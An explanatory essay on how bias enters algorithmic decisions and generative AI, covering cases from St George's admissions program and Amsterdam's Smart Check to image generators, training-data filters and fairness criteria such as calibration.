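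### A program built to agree with a selection panel

In the 1980s St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a computer program to decide which applicants to interview. Its author had studied how the selection panel chose, and adjusted the program until its gradings correlated 90 to 95 per cent with the panel's. A person wrote the rules, so this wasn't machine learning, but the aim was the same as in training a model on decision labels.

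*A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) reports that the Commission for Racial Equality, a British public body, found St George's Hospital Medical School in London guilty of racial and sexual discrimination in admissions. Two of the school's lecturers had alerted the Commission. The school's screening program guessed applicants' ethnic origin from their surname and place of birth, and gave lower scores to women and to people with non-European names. Investigators could read these penalties in the program, which they couldn't have done with the selection panel's private judgments.

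It is therefore established that the program discriminated. The way its author built it strongly suggests that the panel had discriminated in the same way. The number of people harmed is estimated at up to 60 a year. The problem probably extended beyond one school. Among medical school applicants in 1981, those with non-European surnames were less likely to be accepted than others with similar academic qualifications.

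The school had treated agreement with the panel as a sign of quality. Suppose a panel considers 200 applicants and rejects 20 of them because of their names, although they are as good as the people it interviews. A program that copies the panel agrees with it in all 200 cases. A program that judges those 20 on merit, and otherwise matches the panel, agrees in 180 cases, or 90 per cent. This fairer program gets a lower score than the copy, and the same score as a program that disagrees with the panel in 20 cases by mistake.

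Agreement with past decisions is a useful test if there are independent grounds for trusting those decisions. The school could have looked for such grounds in how its students later performed, but it had no comparable results for the applicants it refused.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

The evidence about Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is much thinner and comes mainly from one Reuters story, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), based on accounts from five people familiar with the project. From 2014, a team at Amazon built programs that rated job applicants from one to five stars. By 2015, the company had realised that the ratings for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral.

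The models in Amazon's AI recruiting tool learned from CVs submitted over ten years, most of them from men, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018). In *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman writes that the tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's" and candidates from certain women's colleges.

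A shortage of women's CVs doesn't explain these penalties by itself. If 100 of 1,000 past CVs came from women, and the company hired one in ten applicants of each sex, the word "women's" would not help predict who was hired. For the tool to penalise the word, women must have succeeded less often in the data, or the tool must have rewarded resemblance to the typical past applicant or employee. Goodman's account suggests resemblance, but she only presumes that few Amazon engineers had attended the colleges in question. Amazon has not published the labels, so outsiders can't tell whether the cause was prejudiced hiring decisions, a real difference between the applicants or a badly chosen target.

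Amazon's reason for ending the project is also uncertain. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool that discriminated* explains that Amazon edited the tool to treat the offending terms as neutral, then gave it up by early 2017 because it couldn't be sure that the tool would not discriminate in other ways. But *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), Arab News' version of the Reuters story, adds that the technology was returning results almost at random, which would have been reason enough to abandon it even if it had treated men and women alike.

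### Suspicions that become data

A fraud model usually learns from past investigations, and people chose whom to investigate. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the accusations put families in debt and led the government to resign in 2021. Officials had used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles, with nationality as one of its indicators.

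The Dutch tax authority, which paid the benefit, also kept a register of possible fraud in which staff recorded tips and suspicions, many of them unverified. Officials can later mistake such an entry for evidence, and a model can be trained on it as if it were evidence, even if nobody ever followed it up. It is clearer that the authority used nationality than how far old tips affected the algorithm's scores. The Dutch parliament was concerned about both, and in January 2021 it asked the government for a plan to clear up "polluted data", risk models and the use of nationality in all public bodies, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van de rapporteurs* (2023).

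In a later Dutch case, staff at DUO, the agency that pays student grants, checked whether students who claimed to live away from their parents really did. An audit found that staff picked students with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as students of Dutch or European origin (cited in Weerts, 2026, *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights). Records of those visits would contain far more cases from the first group, whatever the true rates of misuse.

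### Rotterdam and Sweden

From 2017 to 2021 Rotterdam gave its welfare recipients a fraud risk score and investigated those with the highest scores. In 2023 Lighthouse Reports, an investigative news organisation, and the magazine *WIRED* obtained the model, its code and its training data. They found that the model was biased against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers. The city told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

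The journalists could establish how the model scored people, but not how often it was wrong, because they had no record of which flagged people had broken the rules. Attributing the higher scores to earlier investigators' prejudice is an inference.

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to select parents for investigation when they claimed a benefit for staying at home with a sick child. In 2024, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* analysed 6,129 investigations from 2017. The journalists had the outcomes of the investigations but not the model itself. The model had selected 5,082 of the cases and the agency had drawn the other 1,047 at random, so the journalists could use the random cases to estimate how often each group made mistakes, unaffected by the model's selection. The table gives ratios between groups.

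| Groups compared | Selection by the model | Selection of people who made no mistake | Share of selections that found a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women to men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign to Swedish background | nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree to degree | 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below to above median income | 3.0 | over 3 | 1.09 |

The random cases showed no evidence that women made more mistakes than men. *Excess use of Temporary Parental Benefit* (2007), an earlier randomised experiment on the same benefit, found that overuse made up 28 per cent of men's total use, compared with 19 per cent of women's.

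Looking only at the last column would have missed most of the problem. Among 1,000 men and 1,000 women, suppose 200 in each group made mistaken claims. If the model selects 100 men and 150 women and is right about half of each, its selections are equally reliable for both groups. Yet 75 of the 800 women who made no mistake are investigated, compared with 50 of the 800 men.

The agency replied that being wrongly selected was not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. It refused to disclose the model's inputs or whether it had trained the model on random samples. The Swedish results are good evidence that the model treated people unequally, but without this information they don't show that it learned to do so from past decisions.

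Sweden's data-protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry into an agency's model in June 2025. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the inquiry that November without ruling on whether the system was lawful, because the agency had stopped using the model during the summer. More broadly, *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), a report by the national audit office, Riksrevisionen, concludes that the Swedish state does not work effectively against ethnic discrimination in public authorities' decisions about individuals.

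### Amsterdam's attempt to correct the data

Amsterdam knew about these risks and tried to remove them before using its model. Caseworkers read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit people's homes. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. In 2019, the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening, aiming to investigate fewer people and find more errors.

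The model used 15 features, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out sex, age and nationality. It learned from 3,400 past investigations, which the city had labelled as worth investigating or not. The city admitted this labelling was open to subjective interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports, which obtained the code and had the city run tests on the real data.

There are several ways to measure who bears the burden of a model's mistakes. The table shows Lighthouse's results for the first version.

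| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread wrongful investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent worse off. By the measure in the last row, Dutch applicants look worse off, because flags against them were more often mistaken.

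The city tested the first model on applications from 2021 and 2022, without consequences for the applicants. It also measured the errors of its own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the model was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch nationals.

It is therefore hard to argue that the model simply copied the caseworkers, but their choices may still have caused its bias. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants to investigators on weaker grounds, fewer of the Dutch cases in the training data would have been worth investigating, which would produce the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth describe. The figures in the table fit this explanation, because they imply that about 47 per cent of the Dutch cases and 60 per cent of the non-Dutch cases were labelled as worth investigating. But the same gap could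 arise if non-Dutch applicants made more mistakes, for example because of the language, or if investigators judged their files more harshly.

The city's correction didn't depend on knowing which explanation was right. It changed the weight of each case in training:

| | Western nationality | Non-Western nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | more weight | less weight |
| Not worth investigating | less weight | more weight |

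Suppose there are 100 Western and 100 non-Western cases, and the labels mark 40 of the Western and 60 of the non-Western cases as worth investigating. To make both rates 50 per cent, a developer can count each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83. The remaining Western cases then count as 0.83 each and the remaining non-Western cases as 1.25. With these weights, nationality and the label look unrelated in the training data.

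However, no individual label changes. Weerts makes a similar point about hiring data. Even if past decisions were prejudiced, the data don't show which CVs the recruiters misjudged, so a method that equalises error rates may select the right people only by luck.

In tests, the reweighted model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate, as intended. The Pulitzer Center reports that it also appeared about 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the bias against men remained, full-time parents fared worse than before, and the gap in the share of flags that were mistaken grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal rates for migrants as a whole could hide unfairness to smaller groups, such as migrant women.

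### Why the bias changed direction

In 2023 the city ran a pilot in which Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the city had hoped, was no better than caseworkers at finding problems, and again failed the fairness test.

| Who did the screening | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
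| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in tests | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Lighthouse could not establish why errors moved from one group to the other. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of the people they dealt with. Lighthouse suggests that the model's cutoff was therefore too low, which would account for the excess of flags. A higher cutoff could have fixed that excess, but the low cutoff doesn't explain the shift between groups.

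The reweighting may have overcorrected. The city had chosen the weights to cancel a gap in past investigations, and if the gap was smaller among ordinary applicants, the same weights would have biased the model against Western nationals. This would explain the change for nationality better than the change for sex, because the city had not reweighted the data by sex. The reweighting could still have affected women if it changed how much the model relied on features that differ between men and women.

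Chance may also have played a part. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, or about 22 per cent more women than men. A gap at least that large would arise about one time in seven even if the model treated both sexes alike. If it wrongly flagged 293 women and 240 men, the percentage gap would be the same, but chance would be an unlikely explanation.

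Another possibility is that the officers checking the flags were biased. An application counted as wrongly flagged only if an officer decided it was not worth investigating. Suppose the model flags 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants, and 40 in each group have done nothing wrong. If the officers clear all 40 of the Dutch applicants but only 30 of the non-Dutch, the city will record more wrongful flags for the Dutch. The model will look biased against Dutch applicants, even though the officers were harsher on non-Dutch applicants. The city had tested its correction against the same kind of human judgments that it distrusted in the training data.

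A parallel check by caseworkers would have helped separate these explanations, but accounts differ on whether one took place. The Pulitzer Center writes that a human reviewed the same applications, while Lighthouse says the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The city's description, in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, mentions an officer who checked the applications that Smart Check had flagged. Lighthouse also had to rely on results the city calculated for it, and the city could not fully reproduce its earlier figures.

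Amsterdam stopped the Smart Check pilot in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000 on development. The city went back to screening by caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on it, called the return to caseworkers "a bit like no decision". Some of the team had wanted another year to test and refine the model.

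Weerts recommends using labels from a random sample to estimate error rates reliably. The 14 data professionals she interviewed gave several reasons why this is difficult. Inspectors see little point in checking people who are almost certainly innocent, and the sample must be very large where violations are rare. Sweden's comparison was feasible partly because mistakes were common. In a random sample used to estimate fraud in the same benefit, 20.2 per cent of applications contained at least one wrongly paid day. In Amsterdam, a council representing welfare recipients put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3 per cent. At that rate, a random check of 1,000 applications would find about 30 cases of fraud, too few for a reliable comparison between groups.

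## Text and images compared with population figures

The language model behind a chatbot learns to predict the next word of a text, and an image generator learns to produce pictures that fit their captions. Neither kind of training data has a single label like "repaid" or "approved", or specifies what proportion of engineers should be women. Researchers therefore count how often women appear in the output and compare the result with an outside figure, usually from labour statistics.

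Suppose women hold 30 per cent of a country's engineering jobs, appear in 20 per cent of the pictures of engineers in a training set, and appear in 10 per cent of those a generator produces. A fourth number is the share of engineering jobs women would hold in a just society. People dispute that share, and the table uses 50 per cent for the sake of argument.

| | Women among engineers | Gap from the row above |
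|---|---|---|
| Just society | 50% (disputed) | |
| World today | 30% | 20 points, historical bias |
| Training data | 20% | 10 points, sampling distortion |
| Model's output | 10% | 10 points, amplification by the model |

Sampling distortion is statistical bias, because the pictures misrepresent the workforce. It can arise even if the training set is a perfect sample of the web, since people don't post pictures of engineers at random. Amplification comes from the program rather than the data. For example, a program that always drew the most common kind of engineer would turn a 20 per cent share into zero. Someone who thinks 30 per cent reflects free choices will say there is no historical bias.

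An audit that compares only the output with population figures finds a gap of 20 points but can't show how much of it came from the training data. The gaps can also cancel out. If the developer adjusts the generator until 30 per cent of its engineers are women, the audit will find no gap, although the training data are as distorted as before. Most studies measure only two of the four numbers, and some studies appear to disagree because they measure different pairs.

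### Word associations and the labour force

The early evidence concerns word embeddings. In an embedding, a program represents each word as a list of a few hundred numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it, so words used in similar ways get similar lists. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, tested an embedding built from about 840 billion words of web text. They gave each occupation a score:

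score = (average similarity to female words − average similarity to male words) / standard deviation of all these similarities

The female words included "woman" and "she", and the male words included "man" and "he". If "nurse" had an average similarity of 0.40 to the female words and 0.30 to the male words, with a standard deviation of 0.08, its score would be 1.25.

The scores for 50 occupations correlated at 0.90 with women's share of the jobs in US labour statistics for 2015. For first names that both sexes use, the correlation with census figures was 0.84. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues call such associations "veridical", meaning that they match the facts. But the same embedding placed European American names closer to pleasant words, such as "love" and "peace", than African American names, an association that no population figure could make correct. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan describe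 text as containing "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases" in the version published in 2017, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*.

A correlation of 0.90 doesn't mean that the text has the right proportions. If women hold 20, 40 and 80 per cent of the jobs in three occupations but account for 10, 20 and 40 per cent of the mentions, the correlation is perfect, even though women's share of the mentions is only half their share of the jobs. The scores also have no natural unit. They show that web text ranks occupations much as the labour market does, but they don't measure women's share in the training data.

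Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, tracked these associations in embeddings of American books and other texts from each decade of the twentieth century. In every decade from 1910 to 1990, occupations with more women were more strongly associated with women. As women entered more occupations between the 1950s and the 1990s, their average association with men weakened. A given association score corresponded to about the same share of women in every decade.

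Garg and colleagues then asked whether the associations followed the workforce or people's ideas about it. They had online workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation was. The ratings alone explained 66 per cent of the variation in the embedding scores, and women's actual share of the jobs alone explained 41 per cent. When a single regression included both, the ratings still predicted the scores, but the actual share added nothing distinguishable from chance. This suggests that where belief and fact differ, text is closer to belief, so an accurate record of what people write can still give a distorted picture of who works where. The workforce may still influence the text, because stereotypes partly depend on who does which job.

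### Image search

In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) collected the top 100 Google image results for each of a range of occupations in July 2013 and paid people to label the sex of those shown. They dropped occupations with ambiguous results, which left 45.

For an occupation where half the workers were women, their model predicted that 45 per cent of the images would show women. They also found some evidence, just short of statistical significance, that the results exaggerated whichever sex was in the majority. In male-dominated occupations both effects reduced the share of women shown, while in female-dominated ones they roughly cancelled out. Some gaps were much larger. Women made up 27 per cent of American chief executives but 11 per cent of the people in the image results, according to Langston (2015).

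Kay and colleagues could not tell whether the distortion came from the images on the web or from Google's ranking of them. Of the four numbers, they had those for the world and the output (the search results), but not the one for the data (the images on the web).

Pictures can also show men and women in the correct proportions and still portray them differently. Kay and colleagues noticed that many of the female construction workers in the results were sexualised caricatures who almost certainly did not work in construction. In general, people rated images of an occupation's majority sex as more professional and less inappropriate.

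To test whether such results affect what people believe, Kay and colleagues asked participants to estimate women's share of various occupations. Two weeks later, the researchers showed them search results with an altered balance of men and women and asked again. The search results had a weight of about 7 per cent in the new estimates, so raising the share of women in the results by 50 percentage points would raise an estimate by about 3.5 points. Because participants answered immediately after seeing the images, the experiment does not show how long the effect lasts.

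### Do image generators exaggerate?

For *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for 100 faces in each of ten occupations. They then used CLIP, the component that links text and images in Stable Diffusion, to identify the demographic group each face most resembled. By this measure, 99 per cent of the generated software developers were white, compared with 56 per cent of software developers in the United States, and every generated nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant was female.

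The results did not always exaggerate the real majority. White people made up a larger share of America's cooks than of its chefs, but the generator produced mostly non-white cooks and mostly white chefs. Bianchi and colleagues argue that the generator's output reflects social prestige as well as population figures, since chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks. The study covered only ten occupations, too few to establish this. The classifications are also imperfect, because CLIP had to assign every face to one of two sexes and one of three races, but misclassification is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one for software developers.

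These results compare the output with the world, so they don't show whether the generator made its training data's bias worse. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, could check this because the training data, a collection of web pictures and captions called LAION, were public. For 62 occupations they compared women's share of the generated images, G, with their share of the training images, T, and defined amplification as

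A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|.

In the invented example, this difference is 40 − 30, or 10 percentage points. The average was 12.6 points across all the occupations that were skewed in the same direction in the data and the output.

Most of this gap came from the way people write captions. Caption writers indicated the person's sex in nearly 60 per cent of captions, and did so more often when that sex was unusual for the job. They specified the sex of 68 per cent of the female mechanics but only 30 per cent of the male ones. The researchers' prompts, such as "a photo of the face of an engineer", never included the person's sex.

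Suppose the 20 per cent of women in the example comes from 1,000 pictures with two kinds of caption:

| Caption | Pictures | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Indicates the person's sex | 400 | 140 (35%) |
| Says only "engineer" | 600 | 60 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 200 (20%) |

A generator that produces 10 per cent women for the prompt "engineer" has matched the share of women in training images captioned only "engineer". It seems to amplify the bias only when compared with all training images of engineers, where the share of women is higher because they include images with captions like "female engineer".

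Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with captions that were more like the prompts.

| Comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.6 points |
| Captions that don't indicate sex | 8.7 points |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.8 points |
| Both restrictions | 4.4 points |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.7 points |

The paper calls the last figure a lower bound because people don't write prompts like the captions used here. The figure is also low partly because many of those captions specified the person's sex. For captions that didn't, amplification was 2.1 points.

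This is good evidence that the generator mostly reproduced its data, at least for the two early versions of Stable Diffusion they tested. It doesn't make the output more representative. A person who types "engineer" still gets 10 per cent women, and the comparison Bianchi and colleagues made with the workforce still stands. The likely remedy does change, however. If a mismatch between captions and prompts is at fault, a developer can rewrite the captions to resemble what users type, as Seshadri and colleagues suggest.

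Newer image generators have not improved steadily. For *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion. On average, women hold about half the jobs in these occupations in the United States.

| Version of Stable Diffusion | Women in the images | Average gap from labour statistics |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 23.0% | −27.1 points |
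| 2.1 | 22.7% | −27.6 points |
| XL | 19.0% | −31.2 points |
| 3 Medium | 29.9% | −20.4 points |

Exaggerated stereotypes can't account for all of this. Women make up 82 per cent of American social workers, so exaggeration would push their share of the images towards 100 per cent, but only 22 per cent of the social workers in version 2.1's images were women. The generators seem to over-represent men in general, and to do so much more than the search results that Kay and colleagues studied.

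Gupta and Brown used software to classify the faces, and one of them checked a sample of 50 and agreed with the software on 48. The check is small, but the overall gaps are too wide for its size to matter much. For some occupations, the choice of labour statistic matters more. "Cleaner" could mean a janitor (29 per cent women) or a housekeeper (89 per cent), and they used a weighted average of 46 per cent.

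None of the four versions is a current leading model, and there is less evidence on commercial generators. In a small comparison covering five occupations, 68.5 per cent of the people drawn by OpenAI's GPT-image-1 were men, against 84.5 per cent for the Stable Diffusion versions. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports that Midjourney drew a man in 73.9 per cent of 134 images for 67 occupations. That figure alone doesn't show a distortion, because it depends on how many of the occupations employ mostly men. Midjourney drew men in 82.1 per cent of the images when the prompt named the occupation and 65.7 per cent when it described the role.

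### An age gap that the workforce does not have

Women are a minority of engineers in both the workforce and the data, so it is hard to tell whether the data reflect the imbalance accurately or exaggerate it. Age is easier to test because Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found no clear difference between the ages of working men and women in US census data since 2009. If pictures of workers show younger women and older men, the workforce does not explain the difference.

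One study examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, the film database IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. These included 657,035 Google images for 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "banker". People had judged the age and sex of each face in these Google images. Women looked younger than men, and the difference was larger for occupations with higher status and pay.

Guilbeault and colleagues matched 867 of the categories to the census. They compared ages by industry because the census data did not give age and sex together for single occupations. In production and in services, women were older than men in every census year they examined, but Google's images showed men as older. This is statistical bias if the images are meant to represent workers.

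In the same study, female celebrities photographed on IMDb are on average 6.5 years younger than male ones, based on their real ages. The photographs may accurately reflect whom the film industry chooses to make famous. A model trained on them would learn a historical bias if its task were to depict film stars, but a statistical bias if its task were to depict workers in general.

Text showed the same association. In GPT-2 Large, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, the categories most associated with men were also those most associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other language models gave similar results.

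Guilbeault and colleagues ran an experiment with 459 Americans to test whether the images affect beliefs. Some participants searched Google for images of occupations and uploaded one for each, while a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone then estimated the average age of people in the occupations. Participants who had uploaded a picture of a woman for an occupation gave estimates 1.75 years lower than the control group's, and those who had uploaded a picture of a man gave estimates 0.64 years higher. The researchers assigned participants to the groups at random, but participants chose which pictures to upload. People who already thought of an occupation as young and female may have picked a young woman, so the images may not have caused the whole difference.

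The final part of the study tested ChatGPT in June 2024, using the small model GPT-4o mini. The researchers asked for 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations and varied only the applicant's name. Résumés for women's names described people who were 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 years less experience than those for men's names. When ChatGPT scored the résumés, it gave higher marks to older applicants, and age raised men's marks more than women's. But young women scored higher than young men. Without access to ChatGPT's training data, the researchers could not tell how much of the gap came from that data and how much from the model. The test also predates the models that companies now use.

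### Filters that choose the text

Before training, developers discard most of the web pages they collect, and their filters can change who is represented. Google built the C4 collection by filtering web pages, and one filter removed every page that contained a word from a list of banned words. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that this filter removed 42 per cent of documents in African American English and about 6 per cent of those in White American English. It also disproportionately removed pages that mentioned gay and lesbian people, including many that were not offensive or sexual.

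If a collection started with 100 pages in each dialect, 58 pages in African American English and 94 in the other dialect would remain, so African American English would fall from 50 to 38 per cent of the total. The missing pages cause the distortion, as missing data on refused applicants does in loan records.

Other filters score pages for quality. The one OpenAI used for GPT-3 favoured pages resembling sources such as Wikipedia and books. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this kind of filter and applied it to articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas were more likely to pass.

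A filter of this kind copies someone's earlier judgment about which writing is good, much as the admissions program at St George's copied a selection panel. Later filters often copy another model's judgment instead. For FineWeb-Edu, a collection released in 2024, the company Hugging Face had a language model rate sample pages for educational value. It then trained a smaller classifier to imitate the ratings and used it to select which pages to keep.

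Whether such selection is a fault depends on what the data are for. A developer who wants a model to explain physics has good reason to prefer textbooks to a representative sample of the web. The same selection becomes a sampling problem if people expect the model to understand every dialect equally well. Both studies measured which text the filters kept, so they don't show how much the filtering changes a model's answers.

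### Correction after training

Developers also change a model's behaviour after it has learned from the web, which can push its output past the population figure in the other direction. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) studied OLMo 3, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data and a copy of the model after each stage. They asked four successive versions for stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying the workers' sex, then used another model to identify the sex of each main character.

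Women made up a larger share of the characters in the models' stories than of workers in US labour statistics, except in the occupations most dominated by men. Each stage of further training strengthened this tendency. By the last stage, the odds of a female character were 3.14 times those of the original model. If the original model had written about women in half its stories, the final model would write about them in 76 per cent.

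The data for the first stage of further training don't explain the shift. They contained only 7.7 per cent more female words than male ones, and for most of the 15 occupations they mentioned men more often than women. Gadhia and colleagues did not check the data for the later stages in the same way. The original model also needed a differently worded prompt, because it could only continue a text, not follow instructions. Part of the apparent change could therefore come from the difference in wording, the same kind of mismatch that Seshadri and colleagues found with captions.

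*Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas* (2025), which compared fictional workers from four language models with labour statistics for 41 occupations, also found a modest excess of women, along with too few White and Black workers. The large shortage of women in the image generators' output therefore does not extend to generative models in general.

A correction may work only for the prompts its developer anticipated. After OpenAI added safeguards to its image generator DALL·E, Bianchi and colleagues found that it depicted people of both sexes and varied skin tones when prompted with occupations. But when they asked for a disabled woman leading a meeting, the picture showed her listening to someone else.

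Google's Gemini had the opposite problem in February 2024. Users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 received pictures that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms, and requests for America's founding fathers produced similar results. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive responsible, said the company had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

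The relevant population figure for the soldiers was the makeup of the German army in 1943, which was the product of a racist state. A picture that corrected for that injustice would misinform anyone who wanted to know what the army looked like. The prompt "an engineer" specifies no date or place, so no single figure is correct. Gemini could match today's workforce, or it could show men and women equally often, which might match the workforce of a different society.

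Kay and colleagues had set out nearly the same options for image search in 2015. Designers could leave the stereotypes in place, match labour statistics, or balance the sexes. Matching the statistics would give people a more accurate idea of each occupation. Balanced results might gradually weaken stereotypes, but users might rate them as worse, because participants in the experiments preferred results that fitted the stereotype. Kay and colleagues did not recommend any of the three. Munson told the University of Washington (2015) that he would feel better if designers were at least "making conscious choices".

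Leaving an image generator unadjusted is also a choice, because its images will reflect whatever proportions the captions, filters and training produced. A single picture of one engineer can't match a population figure such as 30 per cent women, so the developer is choosing how often women appear over thousands of requests. The developer also has to decide which requests call for today's figures, which call for historical ones, such as those for 1943, and which call for neither.

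## Whether an accurate record of injustice counts as bias

Suppose a law once barred members of group B from owning property. The law is gone, but their families still have less money than those in group A. A lender now receives 1,000 applications from each group. In both groups, applicants with savings repay 90 per cent of the time and applicants without savings 60 per cent of the time. The lender's records cover every kind of applicant and contain no errors. The lender needs a repayment chance of at least 75 per cent to break even, so it lends only to people with savings.

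| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have savings, and so get a loan | 800 (80%) | 400 (40%) |
| Would repay if given a loan | 840 (84%) | 720 (72%) |
| Good payers who get a loan | 720 of 840 (86%) | 360 of 720 (50%) |

Real cases are more complicated because income and wealth explain only part of such gaps, as Bakker and colleagues found. The example leaves out all statistical faults to isolate historical bias. People who agree on all the numbers in the table still disagree about whether the model is biased and whether the lender has done anything wrong.

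### The case for calling the model unbiased

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) examines eleven statistical conditions proposed as requirements of fairness and accepts only one, calibration within groups, as a possible requirement. A model meets this condition if the outcome occurs as often as predicted in each group. For example, among people given a 90 per cent chance, 90 per cent in each group have the outcome. The lender's model meets this condition but fails demographic parity. It also fails equal opportunity, because it approves 86 per cent of the good payers in group A and 50 per cent in group B.

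Hedden uses a game to argue that such failures don't make a model unfair. Everyone receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random into one of two rooms. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if it is above 50 per cent. The table shows what happens if the coins land heads as often as their labels indicate.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
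| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Wrongly predicted heads | 3 of the 10 tails | 4 of the 10 tails |
| Wrongly predicted tails | 1 of the 10 heads | 4 of the 10 heads |

The algorithm ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to do better. It makes more mistakes in room B only because the coins there are closer to 50 per cent. It violates all ten of the other conditions, even though half the people in each room get heads. Hedden reasons that if a perfectly fair procedure can violate a condition, fairness doesn't require that condition.

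He then replaces the coins with people whose characteristics result from an unfair society, and again assigns them to the rooms at random. The algorithm still treats nobody unfairly because of their room. But a randomly assigned room doesn't affect anyone's savings, whereas membership of group B does. Hedden acknowledges this difference. His argument shows that unequal error rates don't prove a model unfair, but it leaves open whether the lender's model is fair. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply that morally distinct types of prediction call for different fairness conditions. Unlike a coin's label, which describes only that coin, a credit model predicts what one person will do from how other people behaved.

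Calibration is also a weak safeguard against unfairness. Suppose the lender ignored savings and gave everyone in group A a score of 84 per cent and everyone in group B a score of 72 per cent. Both scores would be correct on average, so the model would be calibrated. But the lender would refuse everyone in group B, including the 400 people with savings. Hedden says calibration is probably not enough for fairness, and that a fair model may also have to avoid using group membership and its proxies.

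When a fair model has unjust effects, Hedden places the fault elsewhere, perhaps in society or in how people use the predictions. He compares such a model to a congestion charge that falls hardest on poor drivers. A city would do better to keep the charge and cut income tax for lower earners than to exempt those drivers. Similarly, a government could respond to the gap between the groups with reparations or tax changes and leave the credit model as it is. Hedden accepts that reparations may be politically impossible and that the people who build models can't usually change the tax system. In some such cases, he thinks there is good reason to modify or abandon even a fair model.

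### Prediction as a mirror

Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, reaches a conclusion about criminal courts related to that of Rambachan and Roth. The article compares prediction to a mirror held up to the past. If an event happened more often to one group in the data, any accurate method will predict it more often for that group. This applies to a judge's intuition as much as to an algorithm, although intuition reflects the past less clearly.

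Mayson argues that the right response depends on why the groups differ in the data. The data may be distorted, for example if police arrest Black people more often than white people who commit the same offences. Developers should then find a better label, and if none exists, courts should stop making the prediction. But if the groups really do differ in how often the event occurs, adjusting the model only moves the inequality.

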